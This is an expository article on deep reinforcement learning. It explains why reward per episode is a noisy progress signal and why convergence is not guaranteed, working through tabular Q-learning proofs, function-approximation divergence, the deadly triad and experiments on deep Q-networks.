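# Reward per episode as a progress and stopping signal in deep reinforcement learning, and why convergence is not guaranteed

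## Episodes, returns and three meanings of convergence

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error. The agent, usually a computer program, acts in an environment such as a game, a simulator or a physical machine, and after each action it receives a number, the reward. It gets no examples of correct behaviour and must find a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible over time. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network either chooses the actions or estimates how good each one is. Training changes the network's weights a little at a time, often over millions of updates, and a person or a script has to decide when to stop. Most practitioners decide by watching the reward per episode, which is the total reward the agent collects in one complete run of the task. They rely on this number because no general theorem guarantees that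 the updates will lead to a good way of acting, or even that they will settle.

### The training loop

A standard beginner's task is to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart. The pole is hinged to the cart, which slides along a frictionless track. Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, gives the rules on its documentation page *Cart Pole*. At each step the agent observes the state, which consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It then pushes the cart left or right, and earns a reward of 1 for every step. An episode starts with all four values chosen at random between −0.05 and 0.05. It ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps.

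The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, where T is the last step. In cart-pole, the return is the number of steps the agent lasted, which cannot exceed 500. The policy, written π, is the rule that picks an action in each state. Because the start is random, and the policy may be too, one policy produces different returns in different episodes. The expected return J(π) is the long-run average of these returns. Reward per episode, the number on the progress chart, estimates J(π) by averaging the returns of the episodes actually run. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. The optimality gap of any other policy is the difference between the optimal expected return and its own.

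Most algorithms maximise a discounted return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, rather than the plain sum of rewards. The discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a perfect cart-pole episode of 500 steps has a discounted return of 99.3, and an episode that fails at step 200 has one of 86.6, but the chart shows them as 500 and 200. The practitioner is therefore watching a different quantity from the one the algorithm maximises. The two usually, but not necessarily, rise together.

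Many algorithms use Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected discounted return of taking that action there and following a given policy afterwards. An agent with good estimates can act greedily, always taking the action with the highest Q-value. But an agent that only acts greedily may never discover that another action is better, so it also has to explore. The common method, ε-greedy, picks a random action with a small probability ε and the greedy action otherwise. During training, the agent acts for a while, stores what happened, adjusts its weights, and repeats the cycle with the adjusted weights.

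### What "converged" can mean

Write θₖ for the weights after k updates and πₖ for the policy that those weights produce. Someone who reports that a run has converged could mean any of the following:

1. Parameter convergence: θₖ approaches one fixed set of weights.
2. Policy convergence: in every state, the probabilities that πₖ gives to the actions approach fixed values.
3. Return convergence: J(πₖ) approaches a fixed number.

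The reward curve gives direct evidence only about return convergence, and that evidence is noisy. If the policy converges, so does the expected return, at least in tasks with finitely many actions, bounded rewards and a time limit. But the expected return can converge even if the policy doesn't. In cart-pole, a policy that keeps the cart at the centre scores 500, and so does one that lets it drift two units to the left by the last step. Training could keep moving between such policies indefinitely while the reward curve stayed flat at 500.

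Cart-pole's maximum return is known, so it doesn't show the more serious problem, which is that return can converge far below an unknown maximum. A smaller task with a single state and three buttons, where each press is a whole episode, can show this. Buttons A and B each give a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, and button C always gives 3. The agent keeps one estimate per button, starting at 1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. In every round of training it presses A and B once each, and moves each one's estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward it received. It never tries C. The estimates for A and B change with every reward, so they never settle, and the greedy policy keeps switching between the two buttons. Yet the expected return of the greedy policy is exactly 1 in every round. The return has therefore converged although the parameters and the policy have not, and it is a third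 of what the agent could get by pressing C.

If the step size instead shrinks so that each estimate is the average of that action's rewards so far, both estimates converge to 1, but the lead still switches between A and B infinitely often. The parameters therefore settle while the greedy policy does not. Endless switching of the greedy policy while the parameters stay bounded is called chattering. *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the term for this case, in which the parameters converge, and warns that there is often no way to check how the alternating policies compare with the optimal one. If B's larger reward is cut from 2 to 1.8, the estimates converge to 1 and 0.9, the greedy policy settles on A, and the return settles at 1. The parameters, policy and return have then all converged, even though C would give a return of 3.

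The agent in this example fails only because it never explores C. Approximation can also cause failures. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, built simple examples in which an algorithm estimates values approximately, acts greedily on the estimates, and converges to the worst policy that its approximation allows. They attribute this to fitting the estimates to states the current policy visits often, while the greedy choice can depend on states that policy rarely or never visits.

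A policy can also converge while its parameters keep changing. Many networks turn action scores into probabilities with the softmax function. With two actions, the better one gets a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the difference between its score and the other's. A difference of 4.6 gives 99%, 6.9 gives 99.9%, and no finite difference gives 100%. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) notes that, outside degenerate cases, softmax policies therefore reach an optimal policy only as some parameters go to infinity. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves that gradient ascent does reach an optimal policy in the limit when every state-action pair has its own parameter, but training until those parameters stopped changing would never end.

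An agent's policy can keep changing after its reward curve has gone flat. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, trained two kinds of Q-value agent on 15 Atari video games and compared the greedy action before and after a single update, on states from the agent's own stored experience. In a typical run, the greedy action changed in about 10% of states. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, the median answer was 1,000. Late in training, when performance had stopped changing, each update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states, even in Pong, where the policy was arguably optimal by then. Most of the switches were between actions with different effects, though some may be harmless because the player's choice hardly matters at many moments in a game.

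The height of the flat part also does not show how much better the agent could do. In *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, Barto and Dietterich compare the agent to a person walking around with a mobile phone in search of good reception. The signal bar measures reception only at the current spot. To know how far it falls short of the best, the person would already have to know the best spot. Similarly, examining one policy alone cannot show that it is the best, because that depends on how it compares with the others. Cart-pole is an exception because its time limit fixes the maximum return at 500, but for most tasks of interest nobody knows the maximum.

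### Why there is no validation set

Deciding when to stop training is easier in supervised learning, where a network learns from examples with known answers. An engineer training an image classifier sets aside some labelled pictures, the validation set, and periodically computes the network's average error on them. The pictures and labels stay the same, so the error after 1,000 updates is directly comparable with the error after 50,000. If the validation error starts to rise while the error on the training pictures keeps falling, the network is overfitting and the engineer stops.

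In reinforcement learning the policy produces its own data. An untrained cart-pole agent drops the pole within a few dozen steps, so it learns from falling poles, while a trained one sees almost only upright poles. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013) describes how this can create a feedback loop: if moving left looks like the best action, samples from the left-hand side will dominate the training data, and if the preference switches to the right, the data will switch too. In Q-learning, the method the paper adapts, the network also trains towards targets computed partly from its own current estimates, whereas a supervised learner's targets are fixed before training begins. Training error can therefore fall because the estimates have improved or because the agent now mostly visits states it already predicts well, and it can rise because the agent has reached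 new and better parts of the game.

Methods that adjust the policy directly have the same problem to a greater degree. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, a commented implementation of the simplest such method, warns against trusting the "loss" that the code minimises. This loss has the right gradient at the current weights, on data from the current policy. After one step it is no longer connected to performance, and driving it down on a fixed batch of data usually ruins the policy. *Extra Material* states, "The loss function means nothing", and advises practitioners to care only about average return.

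That leaves the direct test of running the policy and adding up the rewards. This measures what training is meant to improve, and its scale stays the same throughout, but the results are hard to interpret.

### A noisy curve

Mnih and colleagues put the difficulty in a form that still serves. Their system, the deep Q-network or DQN, learned seven Atari games from raw screen images. After every 50,000 updates, about half an hour of training, they ran the current policy for 10,000 steps with 5% random actions and recorded the average total reward per game. In supervised learning, they wrote, one can easily track progress on the training and validation sets, but this average was "very noisy", because a small change to the weights can greatly change which states the policy visits. On Breakout and Seaquest the curves jumped about so much that learning did not appear to be making steady progress.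 It was, all the same: DQN ended up ahead of all earlier methods on six of the seven games. (They also tracked the network's own predicted Q-values, which rose far more smoothly but are predictions and not scores.)

In cart-pole, a small change to the policy can lower the return and change the data the agent collects. The track ends 2.4 units from the centre, so a policy can let the cart drift by almost 0.0048 units per step and still get a perfect score over 500 steps. Suppose an update raises the drift from 0.0045 to 0.006 units per step. The new policy is nearly indistinguishable from the old one in any single state, but the cart now leaves the track at step 400. The return drops by a fifth, and the agent starts to collect data from a stretch of track it had never reached.

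The 2013 experiment could not establish that this was the main cause. A window of 10,000 steps holds a limited number of games, and random actions alter each of them, so some of the jumping must have been sampling error. In *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) ruled out sampling error for simulated robots. They used deterministic policies and physics and measured the return from one fixed starting state, so any difference had to come from the weights. From each of 600 policies they made 1,000 separate single updates and measured the return after each. For many of the policies, up to roughly a tenth of the updates gave returns less than half the policy's usual one. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, found the same sensitivity with PPO, a popular algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. The return after one further update had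 a standard deviation of about 799 points on a simulated two-legged walker and about 106 on a four-legged one, so the size of the effect varies greatly between tasks.

Episode reward can apparently be noisy even when the training data do not shift. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) trained networks to imitate an expert walker from a fixed set of recordings. This is supervised learning, and the error on a validation set fell smoothly. But the reward that the imitators earned over 1,000-step episodes fluctuated sharply, even between consecutive updates, and it continued to do so when the researchers supplied unlimited fresh recordings. Tiny differences in single actions grow over an episode because each action changes the state in which the next one happens. The same amplification occurs within every episode of reinforcement learning, where the policy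 also affects the data it is trained on.

Mnih and colleagues also reported in the same passage that their training never diverged in any experiment, "despite lacking any theoretical convergence guarantees". Guarantees do exist for agents that store a separate number for every state and action. A recent open textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), lists the assumption that these guarantees transfer to neural networks among its practical pitfalls. Two questions remain. The first is what exactly the theorems guarantee, and for which of the three kinds of convergence. The second is how much a noisy curve of reward per episode can show where the theorems guarantee nothing.

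## Why tabular Q-learning converges

The best-known convergence guarantee covers tabular Q-learning, which keeps one table entry per state-action pair. Watkins and Dayan published the first full proof in *Q-Learning* (1992). More general proofs soon followed in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh, 1993) and *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (Tsitsiklis, 1994). All three papers prove parameter convergence, meaning that the numbers in the table approach the Q-values of an optimal policy. The proofs depend on a property of the equation that those Q-values satisfy.

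### The Bellman equation and the update

The theorem applies to a finite Markov decision process. This is a task with finitely many states and actions, in which the probabilities of the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. Write r(s, a) for the average reward of action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that s′ comes next. Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected discounted return of taking a in s and acting optimally from then on. Acting optimally means choosing the best action in the next state, so

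Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) maxₐ′ Q\*(s′, a′).

This is the Bellman optimality equation. Its right-hand side is defined for any table Q, not only for Q\*, and gives a new table, written TQ. The operator T is called the Bellman optimality operator. Q\* is a fixed point of T, meaning T leaves it unchanged. If r and P are known, we can start from any table and apply T repeatedly. This is called value iteration.

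A Q-learning agent does not know r or P. It takes action a in state s, observes a reward r and a next state s′, and changes one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves towards the target r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′). The target is a random sample whose average is (TQ)(s, a), because the environment draws s′ with the correct probabilities. Jaakkola and colleagues point out that this depends on storing Q-values. The equation for Q-values takes the maximum inside the average over next states, so a single observed next state gives an unbiased sample. The same sampling doesn't work for the values of states alone, because their equation takes the maximum outside the average.

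### Why there is exactly one fixed point

Define the distance between two tables, ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖, as the largest difference between them in any entry. This is the maximum norm. Applying T to both tables shrinks the distance by at least the factor γ:

‖TQ₁ − TQ₂‖ ≤ γ ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖.

To prove this, let d be the original distance between Q₁ and Q₂. For any state s′, let b be the action with the highest value in that state under Q₁. Then the maximum of Q₁ in s′ is Q₁(s′, b), which is at most Q₂(s′, b) + d, which is at most the maximum of Q₂ in s′ plus d. The same holds with the tables swapped, so the two maxima differ by at most d. The entries (TQ₁)(s, a) and (TQ₂)(s, a) contain the same r(s, a), so they differ only by γ times an average of differences between maxima. Each of those differences is at most d, so their average is too, and the two entries differ by at most γd.

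An operator with this property is a contraction, and it has exactly one fixed point. It cannot have two, because applying T would leave both where they were, so the distance D between them would satisfy D ≤ γD, which is possible only if D = 0. A fixed point exists because each sweep of value iteration changes the table by at most γ times the previous change, so the changes shrink geometrically and the tables approach a limit, which T leaves unchanged. After k sweeps, the error is at most γᵏ times the initial error. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) note in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that the number of sweeps needed for a given accuracy therefore grows roughly with 1/(1 − γ) and does not depend on the number of states.

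### The conditions and what they do

Q-learning replaces the exact TQ with noisy samples and updates one entry at a time. For γ below 1, its table still converges to Q\* with probability 1 under these conditions:

1. There are finitely many states and actions, each pair has its own entry, and the rewards have bounded variance. (Watkins and Dayan assumed bounded rewards.)
2. The agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
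3. For each pair, the step sizes α₁, α₂, … at its successive updates have an infinite sum, while their squares have a finite sum. The choice αₙ = 1/n qualifies.

Tsitsiklis first shows that the table stays bounded, so every entry always lies within some distance D of its correct value. By the contraction property, the average target of every entry then lies within γD of the correct value. The updates pull each entry towards its target while the noise averages out, so after some time all entries come within a distance only slightly larger than γD of their correct values, and stay there. Repeating the argument from each new, smaller distance brings the distance below any positive number.

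The second condition is needed because the distance is a maximum over all entries. An entry that no longer receives updates keeps its error, and passes it on to every entry whose target contains it. Finiteness matters for a similar reason: among finitely many entries there is a slowest one, and the next round can begin when that one has arrived. Watkins and Dayan called infinite visiting the most important condition and argued that, with random rewards and transitions, no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one. (They used "episode" for a single step, so their "infinite number of episodes" means infinitely many tries of each action, not infinitely many complete runs.)

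Because the step sizes have an infinite sum, the influence of the table's starting values shrinks to zero. After n updates, the starting value of an entry still has weight (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αₙ), and for step sizes below 1 this product goes to zero only if the sum of the step sizes is infinite. With step sizes 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the sum is finite and the product approaches 1/2, so an arbitrary starting value keeps at least half its weight however many updates follow.

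Each update adds noise with a variance proportional to α², so if the squared step sizes have a finite sum, the total noise from later updates eventually becomes negligible. A constant step size doesn't meet this condition. In the three-button example, where the step size was 0.1, the estimates for A and B keep fluctuating around the correct value of 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.23, however long training lasts.

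Watkins and Dayan's own proof uses an imaginary card game instead of the contraction argument in this form. Every step of experience is written on a card, and the cards are stacked in order, with the initial table at the bottom. To "take" action a in state s, a player searches down from the top for a card with that state and action, then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α. If it lands heads, the player collects the reward on the card, moves to the next state written there and continues with the cards below. On tails, the player keeps searching. The current Q-table holds exactly the optimal values of this game. As the deck grows, the game's rewards and transition probabilities approach those of the real task, so its optimal values approach Q\*. The infinite sum ensures that the player almost never reaches the bottom card, and the finite sum of squares ensures that the outcome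 averages over many cards.

Tsitsiklis extended the theorem to agents that explore according to their own current estimates, as ε-greedy agents do. The 1992 proof had implicitly assumed that the choice of which entry to update did not depend on what the agent had experienced. All three papers also cover the case without discounting, provided that every policy is certain to reach an end state eventually.

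Let g be the smallest gap, across all states, between the Q\*-value of an optimal action and that of the best suboptimal action. Because the table converges to Q\*, every entry eventually stays less than g/2 from its Q\*-value, and from then on the greedy policy is optimal. If several actions tie for best, the greedy policy may keep switching between them forever, but its expected return stays the same. The expected discounted return of the greedy policy therefore converges to the optimum. The reward that the agent collects in training may not, because the agent has to keep exploring. If 5% of its actions are random, its reward curve shows the return of that partly random policy.

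### A stopping test when the model is known

Value iteration has something that reward curves lack, a stopping test with a proof behind it. Suppose the two latest tables differ by at most δ in every entry, and let e be the unknown distance from the newer table to Q\*. The older table is then at most δ + e away from Q\*. Applying T to the older table gives the newer one and shrinks the distance by the factor γ, so e ≤ γ(δ + e). Solving for e gives

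e ≤ γδ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01/0.01 = 0.99, so a table that last changed by 0.01 may still be wrong by 99 times that amount. *Bounding Fixed Points of Set-Based Bellman Operator and Nash Equilibria of Stochastic Games* (2020) quotes an equivalent test from a standard textbook, which stops when the change is below ε(1 − γ)/(2γ) and guarantees that the newer table is within ε/2 of the optimum.

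The error can equal the bound. For example, a task with one state and one action might give a reward of 1 at every step forever. With γ = 0.99, the correct value is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. Value iteration from zero gives 100(1 − 0.99ᵏ) after k sweeps. The change per sweep first drops below 0.01 at sweep 460, when the value in the table is 99.02. The remaining error, about 0.98, is exactly 99 times the last change.

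A small error in the values can still lead to a wrong choice of action. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, give the matching bound for the policy. If two successive tables of state values differ by less than δ, the greedy policy falls short of the optimal return by at most 2γδ/(1 − γ) in any state, or 1.98 with the same numbers. They add that in practice the greedy policy is often optimal long before the values have converged.

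### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem guarantees convergence in the limit but doesn't bound how long the table takes to get close. Suppose a Q-learning agent faces the one-state task, starts from zero and uses step sizes 1/n. All the conditions hold, and there is no noise. But the nth update multiplies the error by 1 − 0.01/n, which is so close to 1 that after a million updates the table's value is about 13.4 instead of 100. Getting within 1 of the correct value would take about 10²⁰⁰ updates. Chen and Maguluri (2026) warn in *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* that convergence can be arbitrarily slow when step sizes are proportional to 1/n and the constant of proportionality is too small.

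The agent also can't tell from its table how large its remaining error is. The millionth update in this example changes the entry by less than 0.000001. The value-iteration test would take that change to mean an error below 0.0001, but the true error is about 86.6. The test fails because a sampled update moves the entry only by α times the gap between target and entry, so a small enough α makes the change small even when the error is large. Dividing the change by α recovers the gap, which gives the correct error in this task, where nothing is random. In a random task, a valid bound needs the average gap for every state and action, but the agent observes only individual random gaps, mostly from pairs it visits often. Estimating a bound from data requires additional methods, such as the upper bounds on a policy's error that Belomestny (2021) constructs.

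Practitioners often break the conditions as well, most commonly by keeping the step size constant. Chen and Maguluri bound the mean squared error of Q-learning in that case by the sum of two terms. One shrinks geometrically with the number of updates, and the other is proportional to α and never shrinks. A smaller step size lowers this floor but slows the approach to it. A run can therefore level off at a height that depends on its step size, and more training with the same step size will not remove the remaining error. (If rewards and transitions are deterministic there is no noise to average out, and constant steps do no such harm.)

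An agent can explore too little even if its probability of trying an action never reaches zero. Suppose the three-button agent presses the good button, C, with probability 1/k² in round k, starting from the second round. The chance that it never presses C is one half. If the probability were 1/k instead, it would press C infinitely often.

Recent work has replaced the limit with explicit rates. Peng (2026), in *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning*, considers an agent that learns from one long trajectory, collected by a fixed policy, with rewards between 0 and 1. With a suitable constant step size, every entry is within ε of Q\* with high probability after about

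1/((1 − γ)⁴ μ ε²) + h

steps, for ε up to 1 and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here μ is the long-run share of steps spent on the rarest state-action pair, and h measures how long the trajectory takes to get from one pair to another. With γ = 0.99, a thousand equally frequent pairs and ε = 1, the first term alone is 10¹¹, a hundred billion steps for an error of 1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

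This is a worst-case figure, and many tasks will be far easier. But Chen and colleagues present a task with only four states and two actions on which plain Q-learning needs a number of rounds that grows like 1/(1 − γ)⁴, up to logarithmic factors, so the fourth power isn't just a weakness of the proof. The rate doesn't give a stopping rule, since μ and h are usually unknown. Peng gives a way to set the step size from visit counts without knowing either, but the required run length still depends on both.

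Peng's data come from a fixed policy, whereas most agents change their policy as they learn. *A Minimal-Assumption Analysis of Q-Learning with Time-Varying Policies* (2025) derives convergence rates for changing policies. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2025) also do so in *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L^2*, for a table and a particular form of randomised exploration. When they replace the table with a linear approximation, they can show only that the parameters approach a bounded set. Every step of the classical proof relied on a table, where updating one entry leaves the others unchanged. Watkins and Dayan cautioned that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other representations. A neural network is one such representation, and all its estimates share the same weights.

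## How function approximation lets value estimates diverge

When estimates share weights, an update meant for one state also changes the estimates for other states. These may include the estimate used to compute the update's target, so correcting one error can make the next one larger. In the worst cases the estimates grow without limit, even when every reward is zero and the network could represent the correct values exactly.

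### Where the tabular proof breaks

The proof for tables relies on the Bellman operator T bringing any two tables closer together in the maximum norm. With function approximation, the network usually cannot represent TQ exactly, because it has far fewer weights than the task has states. At best, training finds the function closest to TQ that the network can represent, usually measured by squared error. This function is the projection of TQ, written ΠTQ, and updates move the estimates roughly towards it instead of towards TQ. But Π can push functions apart in the maximum norm by more than T brought them together.

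For example, suppose a task has two states, all rewards are zero, and both states always lead to state 2. The approximator has a single weight w and gives state 1 the value w and state 2 the value 2w, so the correct weight is w = 0. With γ = 0.99, T replaces both values with 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w. The approximator cannot represent two equal values unless both are zero, and its least-squares fit is 1.188w for state 1 and 2.376w for state 2. T lowered the larger value from 2w to 1.98w, but the projection then raised it to 2.376w. Each round multiplies w by 1.188, so the estimates move away from zero. Multiplying a function by 1.188 also multiplies its size by 1.188 in every norm, so the combined update is not a contraction in any norm.

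In *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) identify this as the point where the maximum-norm proof fails. They note that Pineda proposed a convergence proof based on a contraction of this kind, and had to correct it because function approximation destroys the contraction property.

### The same failure, one update at a time

Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* uses the values w and 2w to show how single updates go wrong. The method is temporal-difference (TD) learning, which estimates the value of each state, meaning the expected discounted return from that state under a fixed policy. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward r, TD learning changes the weight by

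α [r + γv(s′) − v(s)] × (the derivative of v(s) with respect to w).

Suppose a single weight w determines the value estimates for two states, w for state 1 and 2w for state 2. State 1 leads to state 2, all rewards are zero, and the agent updates only state 1. With a discount factor γ = 0.9 and a learning rate α = 0.1, the target for state 1 is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, which is 0.8w above the current estimate. Each update adds a tenth of that gap to w, making it 1.08 times as large. After 100 updates, w has grown about 2,200-fold.

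Each update moves the value of state 1 towards its target, but raising w by 0.08w also raises the target by 0.144w, so the gap widens from 0.8w to 0.864w. In general, each update multiplies the gap by 1 + α(2γ − 1). If γ is greater than one half, this factor is above 1 for every positive α, so a smaller step size only slows the divergence.

Now suppose that state 2 ends the episode, and that the agent updates it as often as state 1. The target for state 2 is 0 and its value is 2w, so an update changes w by 0.1 × (−2w) × 2 = −0.4w, which multiplies w by 0.6. One update of each state multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.6 = 0.648, so repeated updates quickly shrink w toward its correct value of 0.

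*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) shows that updating both states equally often does not always prevent divergence. In its version of the example, state 2 leads back to itself, so the target for state 2 is 1.8w instead of 0, and each update of state 2 multiplies w by only 0.96. One update of each state multiplies w by 1.08 × 0.96, or about 1.037, so w still diverges. With three updates of state 2 for every update of state 1, w shrinks. An agent moving through this task would make those extra updates, because it stays in state 2 once it gets there.

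### What on-policy data guarantee

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved a theorem based on this observation. They assume a fixed policy and a linear approximator, whose estimates are weighted sums of fixed features of the state. They measure distance with a norm that weights the squared difference at each state by the share of time the policy spends there. Training on the states the policy visits minimises this weighted error, so Π is an orthogonal projection in this norm and cannot increase distances.

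T shrinks distances in the same norm. At each state, it replaces the difference between two value functions with γ times the average difference at the next states. This averaging cannot increase the distance, because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares, and because the policy's next states occur in the long run with the same frequencies as its current states, which leaves the norm's weights unchanged. T therefore shrinks distances by at least the factor γ, and so does ΠT.

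On-policy TD learning with a linear approximator converges with probability 1 if the policy keeps returning to every state, no feature is a linear combination of the others, and the step sizes meet conditions like those for tabular learning. The estimate it converges to is generally not the best available approximation. In the one-step version, its error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error any choice of weights could achieve, which is a factor of 100 for γ = 0.99. A sharper factor, credited to V. Papavassiliou, is 1/√(1 − γ²), or about 7.1 for the same γ. The bound tightens as the targets contain more observed rewards and less bootstrapping, and the factor is 1 with complete returns.

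The argument fails if the data come from another distribution, because the next states then occur with different frequencies from the states being updated. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy prove that, for any fixed sampling distribution over two or more states, there is some task and linear approximator on which TD learning diverges when the discount factor is close enough to 1.

Their theorem also does not extend to nonlinear approximators. They construct a task with three states, zero rewards and a single parameter, in which the agent learns on-policy. As the parameter grows, the three estimated values trace an outward spiral in a plane. T rotates the current point around the centre and moves it slightly inwards, but the point on the spiral nearest to the result is further out than the current point. The parameter and the estimates therefore grow without limit. The shorter conference version, *Analysis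 of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, adds that this approximator is infinitely differentiable, so the divergence is not caused by a lack of smoothness. Both versions call the example contrived and leave open whether ordinary neural networks can behave the same way.

### Baird's counterexample

Value estimates can diverge even when a linear approximator is richer than a single weight for two states. Baird (1995), in *Residual Algorithms*, had already published a counterexample with seven states and, in its usual modern form, eight weights. *Emphatic Algorithms for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) stresses that the counterexample's features can represent the true values perfectly but make the agent generalise where it shouldn't.

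*High-probability sample complexities for policy evaluation with linear function approximation* (2023) describes a seven-state example with discount factor γ = 0.9 and zero rewards. One action always leads to state 7, and the other leads to one of states 1 to 6 at random. The agent collects data with a policy that visits all seven states equally often, but it estimates the values of the policy that always goes to state 7. The usual approximator gives each state i from 1 to 6 the value 2wᵢ + w₈, and gives state 7 the value w₇ + 2w₈.

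The shared weight w₈ has the same role as w in the two-state example. If it is 1 and the other weights are 0, states 1 to 6 have the value 1, state 7 has the value 2, and every target is 1.8. An average update at any of the first six states raises w₈ by 0.8α, and one at state 7 lowers it by 0.4α. A round of seven updates therefore raises w₈ by about 4.4α, even though setting all the weights to zero would give the exact values. The policy being evaluated would spend nearly all its time in state 7 and supply many more of the updates that lower w₈. When updates are spread evenly over the seven states, the estimates grow without bound.

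### The deadly triad

Sutton and Barto named the combination behind these examples the deadly triad: function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning. All three together make divergence possible but not certain. The two-state example, with γ = 0.9 and an episode that ends after state 2, shows what removing each part would achieve:

- Without function approximation, each state has its own entry. If the entries start at 1 and 2 and the agent updates only state 1, that entry rises to 1.8 and stops. The result is wrong, because state 2 never receives an update, but it stays bounded.
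- Without bootstrapping, the target is the return that the agent actually observes, which is 0. Each update of state 1 multiplies w by 0.9, and w converges to 0.
- Without off-policy learning, the agent updates both states as it passes through them, and w shrinks by about a third per episode.

Each of these options has drawbacks. Tables are impractical for tasks with images or many continuous measurements. Complete returns are noisier than bootstrapped targets and are available only after the episode ends. On-policy learning gives up most of the data that earlier policies collected, and it can still diverge with a nonlinear approximator, as the spiral example shows.

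The guarantee for on-policy linear learning also assumes a fixed policy. When the agent improves its policy as it learns, the weights may keep changing as the policy switches, although Gordon proves in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* that the weights stay bounded for two popular algorithms. Off-policy methods have even weaker guarantees. According to a 2025 university lecture by Hanna, the simplest and most practical of them, including Q-learning, lack general convergence or even stability results.

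### What happens in deep Q-networks

DQN contains all three elements of the triad, yet it learned to play Atari games. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, most research had focused for some time on linear approximators because they had better guarantees, and DQN's success prompted experiments on when training converges despite the triad.

In one of these experiments, van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN variants with 336 combinations of settings on 57 Atari games, three times each, for a total of 57,456 runs of about 20 million frames each. They clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 and used γ = 0.99, so no true Q-value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in absolute value. They called any estimate beyond that limit soft divergence.

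Soft divergence was common. With plain Q-learning, it occurred in 61% of runs. Estimates often rose above a million and then usually fell back below 100. But no run produced values so large that the computer could no longer represent them, which was the researchers' test for unbounded divergence. The frequency of soft divergence in plain Q-learning depended on all three parts of the triad:

| Setting varied | Part of the triad | Runs with soft divergence |
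|---|---|---|
| Observed rewards before bootstrapping: 1 → 10 | Bootstrapping | 94% → 21% |
| Sampling of stored experience: uniform → strongly favouring large errors | Off-policy learning | 52% → 77% |
| Network size: small → larger | Function approximation | 53% → 67% |

The last row surprised the researchers, who had expected larger networks to behave more like lookup tables and therefore be more stable. The larger networks still scored better in the games.

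Estimates also recovered from huge values in the two-state example when van Hasselt and colleagues gave the approximator a second learnable parameter, u, making the values w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). The estimates first grew steeply and then returned to zero. The extra parameter may allow a recovery that isn't possible with a single weight. This is only an analogy for the Atari runs, which were too short to reach top scores and so cannot rule out divergence later in training. Atari runs with unrealistic values tended to score worse, although some played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000, apparently because the estimates still ranked the actions in roughly the right order.

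Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, give a formula that separates the three influences. For a small step size, one average update changes the Q-values approximately as follows:

Q_new ≈ Q + α K D (TQ − Q).

The matrix D contains the share of training data that each state-action pair receives, so off-policy data affect the updates through D. TQ is the bootstrapped target. The entry of K for pairs i and j measures how strongly an update at pair j changes the estimate at pair i. In a table, K is the identity matrix because an update at one pair changes only that pair's estimate.

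If K stays constant, as it does for linear approximators, the update is a contraction in the maximum norm when the step size is small enough and generalisation is weak enough. Weak enough means that, for each state-action pair, the combined influence of updates at all other pairs is at most (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) times the influence of the pair's own updates, or 1/199 times when γ = 0.99. Achiam and colleagues call this condition extremely restrictive, and a network that met it would hardly generalise at all. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so networks that violate it may still train well, but the contraction argument can't explain why.

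They also describe how the parts of the triad can reinforce one another. If the data lack some state-action pair, its estimate changes only through generalisation from other pairs, which may push it slightly too high. Bootstrapping then passes the excess on to the pairs whose targets contain this estimate, and generalisation from those pairs pushes the original estimate up again.

### Methods that restore stability

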